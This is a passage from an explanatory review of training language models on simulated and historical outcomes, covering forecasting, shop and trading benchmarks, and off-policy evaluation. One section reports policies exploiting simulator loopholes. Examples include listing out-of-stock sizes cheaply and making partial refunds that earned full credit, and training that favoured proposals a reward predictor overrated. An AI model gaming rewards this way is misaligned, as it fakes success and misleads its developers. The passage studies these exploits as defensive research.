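| Second (26 to 22) | +2 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

(The end-of-game column leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) The end-of-game reward reinforces the second decision, although it lost 4 points. The dense reward discourages it at every value of λ. With λ = 1, the changes add up to the final score minus the current estimate, so the later mistake also lowers the first decision's credit. A smaller λ reduces the effect of later events on that credit, but makes it depend more on the estimates.

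The team used λ = 0.9, so a change 20 steps later counts for 12% and one 50 steps later for about 0.5%. The final score therefore has almost no direct influence on the credit for early decisions and does not correct any errors the judge makes in valuing early positions.

A dense reward can teach a model bad decisions if its measure of value is poor. Cash is a poor measure for a shop because buying stock reduces cash immediately, and the money comes back only when the stock sells. A model that discounts later rewards would learn to sell its stock without replacing it. StoreBench's dense reward therefore counts stock at its clearance value, and the changes in value at each step add up exactly to the growth in net assets by the end.

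Dubey and colleagues measured a similar problem in a simulated recession. Their loss function adds up the squared distances of variables such as inflation and output from their targets over a short period. A small cut in interest rates raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. The measurements don't show whether a cut would have helped later, but a model trained on this measure would learn to leave rates alone even if cutting them would have helped.

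### Did the dense reward make a better player?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in four phases to play the 120-turn game. The model first practised the last 20 turns, then the last 40, then the last 80, and finally the whole game. The table gives the gain in final score during each phase, averaged over three training runs and measured on 45 held-out positions.

| Turns left at the start | End-of-game reward | Scoreboard reward | Judge reward |
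|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 2.72 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 7.11 | 3.68 | 3.61 |
| 80 | 5.04 | 0.83 | 8.94 |
| 120 | 2.87 | 4.87 | 2.77 |

The judge was clearly the best reward in one phase, with 80 turns left, where traps are still common. It beat both alternatives in all three runs. But each policy continued from its own earlier phase, and with 40 turns left, the policy trained with the judge had gained less than the one trained with the end-of-game reward. Some of the judge's lead may therefore have come from its policy catching up.

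Early in full games, between turns 10 and 29, the judge's estimates had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the final score, compared with 0.35 for the scoreboard. The scoreboard ranked the policies' own positions better than the judge did at every stage of the game. The judge did add information that the scoreboard lacked, and the team estimated that it added the most in the 80-turn phase.

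The team therefore tried hybrid rewards, which start with the scoreboard or the end-of-game score and switch to the judge around turn 35. These had the largest gains in the full-game phase, 5.21 and 5.15 points. But they started from checkpoints trained with the judge reward, while the simple rewards continued from their own, so a larger gain did not necessarily mean a better player. The final full-game scores were nearly the same, at 23.35 for the best hybrid, 23.21 for the end-of-game reward and 23.29 for the scoreboard. The judge alone reached 21.30.

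All of these scores are far above the untrained model's 7.4 points and the 13.2 points of the best agent that relied on prompting alone. Training on simulated outcomes roughly tripled the score, and using the best hybrid instead of a simple reward made almost no difference.

### Forked decisions as preference pairs

Branching can also produce training pairs for the policy itself, without a judge in between. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that completes tasks with software tools. In one scenario, the model has to rewrite a phone reminder using a note stored in another system. At the end, a program checks whether every requirement of the task has been met and gives a pass or a fail.

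The model works through a task once, always taking its most probable action. The system saves the state before each decision and keeps up to ten of these states as forks. At each fork, it restores the state and samples two alternative decisions. The same model then finishes the task from each alternative, again taking its most probable action. If one decision at a fork leads to a pass and another to a fail, the two form a preference pair, with at most one pair per fork.

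The method produced 1,150 pairs. DPO then trained the model only on the decisions that differed, which average about 70 tokens in contexts of more than 3,000. The steps after a decision determine its label, but training does not reinforce them, so it avoids giving credit to everything in a successful rollout.

Training on the pairs raised the model's scores on three tool-use benchmarks from 85.1 to 88.2, from 60.6 to 62.8 and from 52.8 to 56.2. The third gain amounts to three more tasks out of 89. Imitating 30,395 successful examples had already brought much larger gains, for instance from 52.4 to 85.1 on the first benchmark. One sub-score, for requests that need a function the model does not have, fell by 1.5 points. The experiment had no control with shuffled labels, like the one Turtel and colleagues used for their forecasting pairs, so the results do not show how much of the gain came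 from the labels.

This method runs one continuation for each alternative, compared with eight for each Freeciv position. The model doesn't sample randomly during the continuation, so the two branches don't differ because of later chance choices. But a good decision still gets a bad label if the model's most probable continuation contains a mistake.

### The value of a position depends on who plays on

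A replay measures how well a position turns out for the player who continues from it. In chess, a sacrifice may win only if the player finds five accurate moves afterwards. If a weak program plays the continuations, the sacrifice usually loses, and a safer move gets the better label. A stronger policy trained on these labels would learn to avoid sacrifices it could have won with.

The values in Liu and colleagues' labels largely reflect how Freeciv's bots play. The trap rates for the other games also depend on the player. For backgammon and Go, the team used a deliberately weak search program that made a random move 10% of the time, and for Hearts they used completely random play. Better players might turn more of their early leads into wins or come from behind more often, so the rates for expert play could be higher or lower.

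One remedy is to let the policy play its own continuations, as in Davinci-Tool. The labels then fit the policy that made them, but they become outdated as training changes the policy. For the Freeciv judge, the team rebuilt the reference positions every four updates from the policy's recent games and accepted a new set only if its estimates still had a rank correlation of at least 0.2 with the real final scores. In one run, replacing only the reference positions changed the training score from falling by 0.06 points per iteration to rising by 0.06.

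### Fixed opponents and simulated people

A simulator also has to supply the other players. If they always respond the same way, a policy can learn their particular weaknesses. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed opponents with self-play, in which one model plays both sides and so faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves. The games were tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading negotiation.

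The trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%. In self-play, its win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed at 51–52%. The team interprets the first result as exploitation of a static opponent, but a model that was getting better at the games would also win more often. Stronger evidence comes from tests of general reasoning, where scores from training against fixed opponents rose at first and then levelled off below those from self-play.

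In self-play, the reward must account for which side the model played. The first player in tic-tac-toe wins more often, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. The team therefore subtracts the running average reward for that game and side from each reward. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

The same problem affects simulated customers. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents to serve users played by a language model. An agent trained with a nearly deterministic user got higher training rewards than one trained with a more varied user. But when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user in tests, the first agent's performance rose and then fell as training continued, and the second agent eventually overtook it. The first agent showed no decline in tests with the original user model, so a developer who tested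 only with that model would have missed the problem.

### Exploiting errors in the simulator

Training can reinforce any behavior that earns a high reward, including behavior that exploits mistakes in the simulator. Some simulators are themselves models that predict the next state from recorded data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt one for a four-legged robot. The simulator predicted held-out recordings accurately, but none of its 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. Policies trained in it fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes when tested with physics equations instead of learned predictions.

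The recordings contained only good walking, but the new policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy that walked properly. Accuracy on recorded data is therefore a poor test of a simulator for training, because the policy's actions determine which situations arise. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a method with two parts to address this. One part searches for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the real world, and the other improves the simulator against such policies.

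Simulators with rules written by people have loopholes too. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found seven exploits in early versions of their shop. In one, customers reacted to the median price of all sizes of a product, including those out of stock, so an agent could list an out-of-stock size at a low price and charge more for the sizes it had. In another, a refund of 80 cents on the dollar earned full credit for handling a return, so an agent gained nothing by refunding the whole amount.

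The team fixed each loophole and wrote a scripted policy that tries them all. That policy now scores 0.04, while scripted policies that trade honestly score between 0.46 and 0.76. The fixes protect against the known exploits, but a model trained for long enough may still find others.

### What transfers out of the simulator?

Some of what a model learns in a simulator is useful elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) distinguishes habits that work only in poker, such as "King usually wins, so bet", from general methods, such as listing the cases and comparing their expected payoffs. In *SPIRAL*, self-play on the three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the base model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to 39.7%.

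That is substantial transfer, since the training contained no mathematics problems. But the model was a base model, which had not yet received the usual training in following instructions and reasoning. Two models that already had that training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The game results show the same pattern. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model won an average of 59.5% of games across the three training games and three new ones, compared with 18.7% for the base model. The ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model won 57.6% without any self-play. Much of the gain may therefore come from abilities that standard training also brings out.

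Agents trained in a simulator that uses a language model can also improve on tasks outside it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that trained entirely on simulated websites and improved on a benchmark of web tasks. For another system, training on simulated office software worked better than training on the real software, perhaps because the simulation gave more consistent feedback. The survey also warns that such simulators drift from reality when an agent explores states not covered by the simulator's training data.

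For business decisions, the evidence comes from results inside simulators. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. Deliveries take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy, so one order placed in panic can lead to much larger ones further up the chain. Training language models with GRPO on the cost of the whole chain, not just the cost to each company, lowered costs and made very expensive runs rarer. Sampling several answers and combining them did not remove the instability, which suggests that the policy caused it rather than unlucky samples.

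In StoreBench, Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO on five tasks of 7 to 15 simulated days and tested it on 11 other tasks of 30 to 45 days. The average score rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of episodes that ended in profit rose from 3% to 72%. The trained model shipped more orders on time and handled more returns. It also wasted fewer turns, which matters because the test stopped every episode after 150 turns, usually long before the untrained model had finished.

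The trained model learned little about business strategy. It rarely changed prices and ordered less new stock than before training. A script that ships every order and makes no other decisions scored 0.463, and a simple checklist scored 0.638. The trained model scored below the checklist on all 11 tasks and reached the pass mark in 3 of 99 episodes. The result comes from a single training run, which the team adjusted by hand along the way. The test tasks were new, but they used the same catalogue, hidden rules of demand and kind of scripted competitors as the training tasks. The team did not test the model in a real shop.

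## What can a historical record say about decisions that were never made?

A historical record contains the result of the choice that someone made, but not the results of the alternatives, which statisticians call counterfactual outcomes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of routing a message to one of several units. The result shows whether that unit was right, but if it was wrong, the result doesn't show which other unit would have been right. A simulator can restore a saved state and try a different decision, which is impossible with past events.

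Forecasts mostly avoid the problem. A forecast of rain does not change the weather, so a record of whether it rained is enough to score any probability a model might have given. The exception is a forecast that influences the event it predicts.

### Sold-out shelves and untried prices

The shop's records are nearly as good as the weather's when the decision is how much to order. If customers wanted 100 units, a program can calculate the profit from any order. But suppose the shop ordered 80 units and sold out by noon, and nobody counted the customers who left with nothing. Statisticians call this record censored because it shows only that demand was at least 80. An order of 120 would have earned a profit between 80 (if nobody else came) and 480 (if at least 40 more people did).

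A policy that treats sales as demand can get stuck on the wrong order size. If demand is spread evenly between 50 and 150 and the shop always orders 80, its records show sales below 80 on 30% of days and exactly 80 on the rest. The best order would be 80 if those sales were the real demand, but the best order for the real demand is 90. A model trained on the records would keep ordering 80, so new records would never show how far demand exceeds 80.

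The effect of a different price is harder to work out from the record. The shop has always charged 10, and on a day when it sold all 80 units in stock, it made a profit of 320. At a price of 12, it would have made more if at least 67 of those units had still sold. We can't tell whether they would have from sales at 10, however many days the record covers, because that depends on how customers would react to a price they never saw.

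### Reweighting past choices

If the old policy sometimes varied its choices, its records can be used to estimate the value of a new policy. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. In the notation of *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016), μ is the logging policy, which made the recorded choices, and π is the target policy, whose value we want to know. Each of the n records contains a situation x, an action a and a reward r. The inverse-propensity estimator is

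estimated value of π = (1/n) × Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × r.

The fraction gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. Suppose there are 1,000 records, and the old policy chose action B with probability 0.1 and action A otherwise. B earned 0.6 on average. A policy that always picks B gives each B record a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each A record a weight of 0. With 100 B records, its estimated value is

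(100 × 10 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 0.6.

The estimate uses 1,000 records on paper and 100 in practice. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the average over 100 B records has a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.015 for 1,000. Luck in the number of B records adds more noise. With 110 of them, the formula gives 0.66, although B still earned 0.6 each time on average. (Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n removes this error.)

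The estimate becomes less reliable the more the two policies differ. If the old policy chose B once in 1,000 times, there might be a single B record with a weight of 1,000, and the estimated value would be 0 or 1 depending on that one result. If the old policy never chose B, the formula returns 0 however good B is. A model trained on these estimates would learn to avoid any action the old policy never chose.

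Learning is easier for a model that makes its own choices during training than for one that learns from old records, because it knows the probability of each choice and can keep trying all of them. *Narrow Decision Models* shows this for a model that samples one option and learns only whether it was right. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right option or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave that option. On average, the update then moves the model in the direction that lowers its Brier score over all the options. A model trained on old records can't sample options this way, because someone else has already made the choices.

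### Hidden reasons for past choices

The estimator also needs the right probabilities. Suppose the manager did choose a price of 12, on 10% of quiet days and 50% of busy days. Over 500 quiet days and 500 busy days, the average profits were as follows:

| Price | Quiet days | Busy days | Average of the days with this price | Average if charged every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 | 460 | 331 | 360 |
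| 12 | 200 | 500 | 450 | 350 |

A price of 12 is slightly worse as a general policy, but it appears to bring in 119 more on the recorded days because the manager mostly used it on busy days. The estimator corrects this if the records show which days were busy. It gives the high-price days a weight of 10 if they were quiet and 2 if they were busy, and the resulting estimate is 350.

If the manager judged busyness by looking out of the window and wrote nothing down, the best available probability of a high price is the overall share of high-price days, 30%. The estimator then returns 450, which is wrong, and more records would make it more precise without correcting it. This problem is called hidden confounding, which means that something missing from the records affected both the choice and the result.

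Another approach is to train a model to predict the missing outcomes. It can give an estimate even for rare choices, but the estimate is only as good as the model. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) combines the two methods. It starts with the predicted reward for the new policy's choice and adds the prediction errors on the recorded choices, weighted as before. In the example with A and B, suppose the model predicts 0.5 for B. With 110 B records, the combined estimate is

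0.5 + (110 × 10 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.61,

much closer to 0.6 than the 0.66 from weighting alone. As *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) explains, the estimate is unbiased if either the outcome model or the probabilities are correct. In the shop with the unrecorded busy days, both are wrong for the same reason, so combining them doesn't help.

### Treating sepsis

The best-known medical attempt to learn decisions from records has all of these problems. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018), Komorowski and colleagues trained a policy on hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depended on whether the patient survived. In a separate set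 of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the policy recommended.

That pattern does not show that the recommendations would have saved lives. The sickest patients often receive very large doses, far from any moderate recommendation, and they die more often whatever the policy recommends. In *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, asked whether such systems have all the information that doctors acted on, and how much data is left when only records that match the new policy count. Little may be left after a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, only one patient in about 262,000 would have followed the policy through 18 decisions, or three days, and the study had about 96,000 admissions.

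A later study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., 2025), trained a policy only to decide when to add one drug, vasopressin. The policy recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The odds of dying in hospital were about 19% lower when the treatment had resembled the recommendation. Limiting the policy to one decision leaves far more patients whose treatment matches its recommendations, but doctors still had reasons for giving or withholding the drug that the records may not contain. A trial that assigned the treatment at random would rule out those reasons as an explanation for the lower odds of death.

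### What a price history leaves out

A stock's price on Friday is recorded whether a trader bought, sold or did nothing on Monday, so a program can score every possible trade, provided that the trade would not have moved the price. That assumption is reasonable for a small order in a large company's shares. But a large buy order pushes up the price that the buyer pays, and historical prices do not show by how much.

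A backtest has to assume how much an order would have moved the price. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) estimates this effect as the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of average daily volume. For a stock with 2% volatility, an order for 0.01% of the volume would cost an extra 0.02%, and an order for 1% would cost an extra 0.2%. Wang's benchmark also charges 0.05% plus a tenth of the overnight price gap, and caps orders at 1% of the volume.

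Costs of this size can reverse a result. Suppose a policy gains 0.15% before costs each time it buys and later sells. It keeps 0.05% if the purchase and the sale each cost 0.05%, but loses 0.25% if they each cost 0.2%. *Agentic Trading*, a 2026 survey by Xia, You and colleagues, counted 80 trading systems that had been tested on their own trades. The developers of only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

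The choice of stocks can also hide the fact that outcomes are missing. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest US companies. Holding equal amounts of all of them in 2020 would have returned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But no investor could have known in January 2020 to pick these companies over others that looked just as promising and then shrank. Xia and colleagues found controls for this survivorship bias in 48 of the 80 systems.

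Even an accurately measured profit may be a poor reward. In a rising market, almost any purchase makes money, so a model rewarded for raw profit learns to buy. Subtracting the market's return only partly fixes this. A stock with a beta of 1.5, meaning it usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, should gain about 15% when the market gains 10%, and the extra 5 points require no skill. Alpha, the usual measure of skill, is the return left after subtracting the part explained by beta and similar exposures.

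Another common measure, the Sharpe ratio, divides the return above a safe interest rate by its variability. Erratic gains lower the ratio, but a policy that just holds the index can still have a high one in a good year.

### How Trading-R1 scores a decision

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a small language model to write an investment analysis and then choose one of five actions, from strong sell to strong buy. (The similarly named Trade-R1 is a different system, which also scores the reasoning.) The training data covered 14 large US stocks and funds from January 2024 to May 2025. A program labels each day with the action that the model should have chosen:

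1. It smooths the daily prices with a short moving average.
2. It calculates returns over 3, 7 and 15 days.
3. It divides each return by its recent volatility, so a 3% gain counts as 1.5 if returns typically vary by 2%, and as 0.5 if they vary by 6%.
4. It adds the three results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.
5. It ranks the days for each stock. The top 15% become "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and the last 3% "strong sell".

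These labels adjust for each stock's volatility, but not for movements in the overall market. The proportions of the labels are also fixed, so 47% of every stock's days get some kind of "buy" label, even if the stock fell throughout the period.

The printed algorithm also conflicts with the text, which describes forward returns, meaning price changes after the decision. The algorithm's formula compares each day's price with the price 3, 7 or 15 days earlier, which gives the past return. If the training code follows the printed formula, it rewards the model for recognizing a price move that has already happened and is largely visible in the prompt.

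The model receives a reward of 1 for the exact label and 0.75 for the right direction with the wrong strength. Other mistakes are penalised by 0.75 to 2.25. Given how often each of the five labels occurs, a model that ignored its input would average −0.06 by always answering "buy", −0.33 by always answering "hold", and −0.92 by always answering "sell". The reward therefore favours buying before the model has learned anything about a particular company. Xiao and colleagues intended to penalise false optimism more than false pessimism, but the printed table, which has predictions in its rows, does the opposite. If the rows and columns were swapped, always answering "buy" and always answering "hold" would average almost the same reward.

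In a backtest from June to August 2024, Trading-R1 returned 8.08% on Nvidia and 3.34% on SPY, more than any other language model tested. The comparison did not include buying and holding the shares. The S&P 500 rose about 7% in those three months, so an investor who held SPY would have earned roughly twice as much as the model did on it, though perhaps with more risk. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that training on large companies in a rising market gave the model a structural bias towards buying.

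The reward in an earlier version, Trading-R0, subtracted the market's return and a charge for each trade. The team abandoned that version because mixing format and outcome rewards made training unstable. The final reward doesn't correct for the market's return or trading costs.

### Market exposure mistaken for skill

In November 2026, Wang tested how much of language-model traders' returns comes from skill. Six models traded in the falling market of 2022, the crash and recovery of 2020, and the rising market of 2026. Wang then split the returns from 91 runs into alpha and the returns from exposure to the overall market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners.

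No run had a statistically significant alpha, and in the median run the exposures accounted for 78% of the return. In 2022, all six models lost less than SPY on average, but the agents had only 44% of their money in stocks, so the smaller losses alone are not evidence of good judgement. A reward based on beating the index would have reinforced the reasoning that accompanied the cash holdings, whether or not it was sound.

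A single run is weak evidence, because with about a year of daily returns, only an alpha of at least roughly 14% a year would have stood out from chance. The average alpha across all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes much skill in choosing stocks unlikely.

Wang also compared each decision with the same decision for a random stock from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th. The stocks they sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five trading days.

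These agents were prompted and not trained on trading outcomes, so the study does not rule out that such training could teach skill. *TradingMoE* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its trained model beat buy-and-hold by 38 percentage points on stocks and 80 on cryptocurrencies, and kept an advantage in simulated trading that moved forward in time. This is a stronger comparison than Trading-R1's. But a model can beat buy-and-hold by taking more risk, so the lead in cumulative return alone is not evidence of alpha. Some other backtested gains disappear when the test uses data from after the model's training cutoff.

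Wang's random-choice test suggests a better reward for stock picking. Historical prices also cover the stocks the model didn't buy, so the reward can be the chosen stock's return minus the average return of other stocks in its sector over the same days. A purchase that gains 4% while its sector gains 5% would then earn −1 point instead of +4. This removes most of the credit for a rising market, although a model could still increase its reward by picking the riskiest stocks in each sector.

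### Which research idea will work?

Most research ideas have no recorded outcome because laboratories can test only a few of them. Public leaderboards partly solve this problem by listing results for many methods on the same benchmark. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) turns such results into 11,488 pairs of ideas, each labelled with the idea that scored higher. A model sees the research goal and a description of each idea, without the results, and predicts which one scored higher. It gets credit only if it answers correctly with the ideas shown in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

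After fine-tuning on the labels, Qwen3-8B was right on 77.1% of held-out pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The training pairs all came from language-processing benchmarks, and much of the advantage was specific to that field. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the fine-tuned model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. A version trained with reinforcement learning reached 49.1%.

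An earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, added a tool for finding papers and reported 63.6% accuracy on a test of generalization. Mule and colleagues also tried their models on 1,750 pairs from the earlier study's team, and the best model scored 67.5%.

The label on a leaderboard pair is based on real results for both ideas, but the selection of ideas is the weak point. Leaderboards contain methods that somebody thought worth finishing and publishing, while an automated system may generate hundreds of ideas that would fail outright. Mule and colleagues propose their model as a filter for such ideas, but have not measured how well it filters them.

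Peer reviews and citations are available for many more papers. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu et al., 2026) trained a reward model on both, along with artificially constructed pairs. The better version of the model picked the accepted paper over the rejected one in 67.8% of pairs and the more cited paper in 72.4%. These labels can be checked, but they measure approval and attention. A model trained to maximize this reward could learn to propose ideas that reviewers like but that fail in experiments.

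A predictor based on experimental results can also fail once it becomes the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to the design and training of other language models. They calculated that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical training run could take 1.15 million GPU-hours, so they had a second language model predict the gain from each proposal, guided by records of 100 real experiments. Training then favoured proposals whose gains the predictor overestimated. With a fixed set of records, the predictor's rankings of new proposals eventually became worse than random.

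To obtain some of the missing outcomes, the team periodically ran real experiments on proposals that the predictor rated highly and added the results to its records. This largely preserved the quality of the predictor's rankings. On new tasks with standard language models, the trained model's proposals brought an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 6.2 for GPT-6-sol, a frontier model that had seen 300 experimental records. This lead came from larger successes rather than more frequent ones. The trained model won only 51.7% of head-to-head comparisons, and 39% of its proposals made the language model worse.

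## How much do models improve when trained on real outcomes?

Forecasting gives the clearest measure of improvement because developers can score a model against the same recorded results before and after training. In each of five experiments from early 2025 to March 2026, language models trained on resolved questions scored better than their untrained versions. The table covers the three studies that tested yes-or-no forecasts and reported exact Brier scores.

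| Starting model | Training | Test questions | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | DPO, 9,427 pairs | 2,300 from Polymarket | 0.221 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | DPO, 9,427 pairs | the same 2,300 | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | reinforcement learning, about 110,000 questions | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | reinforcement learning, 5,120 questions | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
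| Qwen3-32B | the same run | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 |

Some question sets are harder than others, so a score of 0.179 on one set does not necessarily reflect better forecasting than a score of 0.190 on another.

### Experiments on yes-or-no questions

For the DPO study, Turtel and colleagues collected 12,100 Polymarket questions, such as whether Sam Altman would attend the presidential inauguration. The training questions resolved between July and mid-December 2024, and the test questions resolved from 25 December onward. With each question, the models read a summary of up to ten news articles. Training on pairs ranked by outcome lowered Phi-4's Brier score by 10% and DeepSeek-R1's by 7%. Both then scored close to the much larger GPT-4o, which had a Brier score of 0.196.

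The control copies, trained on randomised labels, scored 0.214 and 0.212. The DeepSeek-R1 control did not improve, but the Phi-4 control achieved a third of Phi-4's total gain. Turtel and colleagues suspect that Phi-4 learned more from the news summaries because its original training data end earlier. Training on real outcomes accounts for an improvement of about 7% in both models. The p-values for this improvement were 0.018 and 0.017, from a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. Both copies answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably have given stronger evidence.

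Turtel and colleagues' reinforcement-learning study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, again used DeepSeek-R1 14B. After training on 10,000 Polymarket questions, the best model scored 0.199. The team then added about 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question, which brought the score to 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a frontier model at the time, scored 0.202, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The market still did much better, at 0.151, but the training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. In simulated bets of one share per question, the trained model made a profit of $52 on stakes of $433, compared with $39 for o1.

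*Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al.) trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on far fewer questions. The model made four forecasts for each question, and GRPO compared their log rewards without dividing by the standard deviation. Training lowered the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by 19% on the generated ones. These are the largest gains in the table, but the model forecast very poorly before training, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. Qwen3-235B, from the same generation but with seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211 and 0.226 on the two sets, respectively, without this training.

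### Open questions and a larger model

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their 52,000 open questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to produce OpenForecaster 8B. The final run took about 1,000 GPU-hours. The test had 302 open questions from five news outlets that had supplied no training questions, and these resolved between May and August 2025. All models received the same news excerpts, none from the month before the question resolved.

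OpenForecaster had a better Brier score on this test than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 15 times as many parameters. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though slightly less accurate than a few other large models. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, however, it beat DeepSeek-R1 but was clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

Mantic fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?", according to its own account, which Thinking Machines published in March 2026. Before training, Mantic's research agents gathered information on each question and added it to the prompt. The model also had a tool for describing several scenarios, each with an estimate of when the event would happen.

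On a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the untrained frontier models. This is a log score, where answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The probability the model typically gave to the actual outcome rose from 65% to 69%. A copy without the research and the scenario tool gained only 3 points from training and ended below 38.6, the full version's score before training.

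This result is less convincing because Mantic's training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test quarter. The test questions were new to the model, but it could have learned from related training questions how some events of that quarter turned out.

### Better calibration or better discrimination?

A model's Brier score can improve because its stated probabilities more closely match how often events happen (calibration), or because it gets better at telling likely events from unlikely ones (discrimination).

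| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all 100 | 50 happened | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for one half, 20% for the other | 40 of 50, and 10 of 50 | 0.16 |
| C | 95% for B's first half, 5% for the other | 40 of 50, and 10 of 50 | 0.18 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A can't tell the events apart. C distinguishes them as well as B does but is overconfident, since only 80% of the events it forecasts at 95% happen. A short program could recalibrate C by replacing each 95% forecast with 80% and making the matching correction to its low forecasts, which would give C the same score as B. Recalibration needs some resolved questions but no change to the model's weights. It doesn't improve A's forecasts, which are already calibrated.

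None of the three studies in the first table tested recalibration as an alternative to training, but two report calibration errors, which allow a rough estimate of its effect. One component of the Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Squaring the published average gap approximates this component, and gives it exactly if the gap is the same size at every confidence level.

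| Test | Calibration error | Total fall in Brier score | Fall due to calibration (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.089 to 0.062 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Generated questions, Qwen3-32B | 0.173 to 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Metaculus, Qwen3-32B | 0.218 to 0.104 | 0.068 | 0.036 |

By this estimate, recalibration could account for more than half of the gain in *Future-as-Label*. A second calculation supports this. Metaculus has found that about 70% of the questions in its main feed resolve to "no". If the 293 test questions had that mix, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21, which is better than the untrained Qwen3-32B and as good as Qwen3-235B. No constant answer could match the trained model's 0.179 at that rate, so the model probably also learned to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

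In the reinforcement-learning study on Polymarket, by contrast, most of the gain came from discrimination. Discrimination also accounts for most of the remaining gap between the model and the market. The market's calibration error was 0.043, and perfecting the model's calibration would remove only about 0.004 of the 0.039 gap between their Brier scores, so the model would need to know more or reason better to match the traders.

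The DPO study has no calibration figures, and its results fit either explanation. Training moved Phi-4's forecasts further from 50%, as it did DeepSeek-R1's. If the original forecasts were too close to 50%, a formula that moved every forecast away from 50% would have had a similar effect. The control with randomised labels doesn't rule this out, because there is no reason to expect training on random labels to move forecasts away from 50%.

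Open questions allow a cleaner check because the model's accuracy is separate from its confidence. In one of Chandak and colleagues' smaller runs, on 20,000 open questions, validation accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4% and the Brier reward rose from −0.009 to 0.086. The untrained model could have scored 0.037 (0.193²) by giving every answer a confidence of 19.3%, so this crude correction accounts for nearly half the gain in Brier reward. The rest came from more correct answers and a better sense of which answers were likely to be correct, though a more careful recalibration might have achieved some of that remaining gain too.

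### Would an ensemble have done as well?

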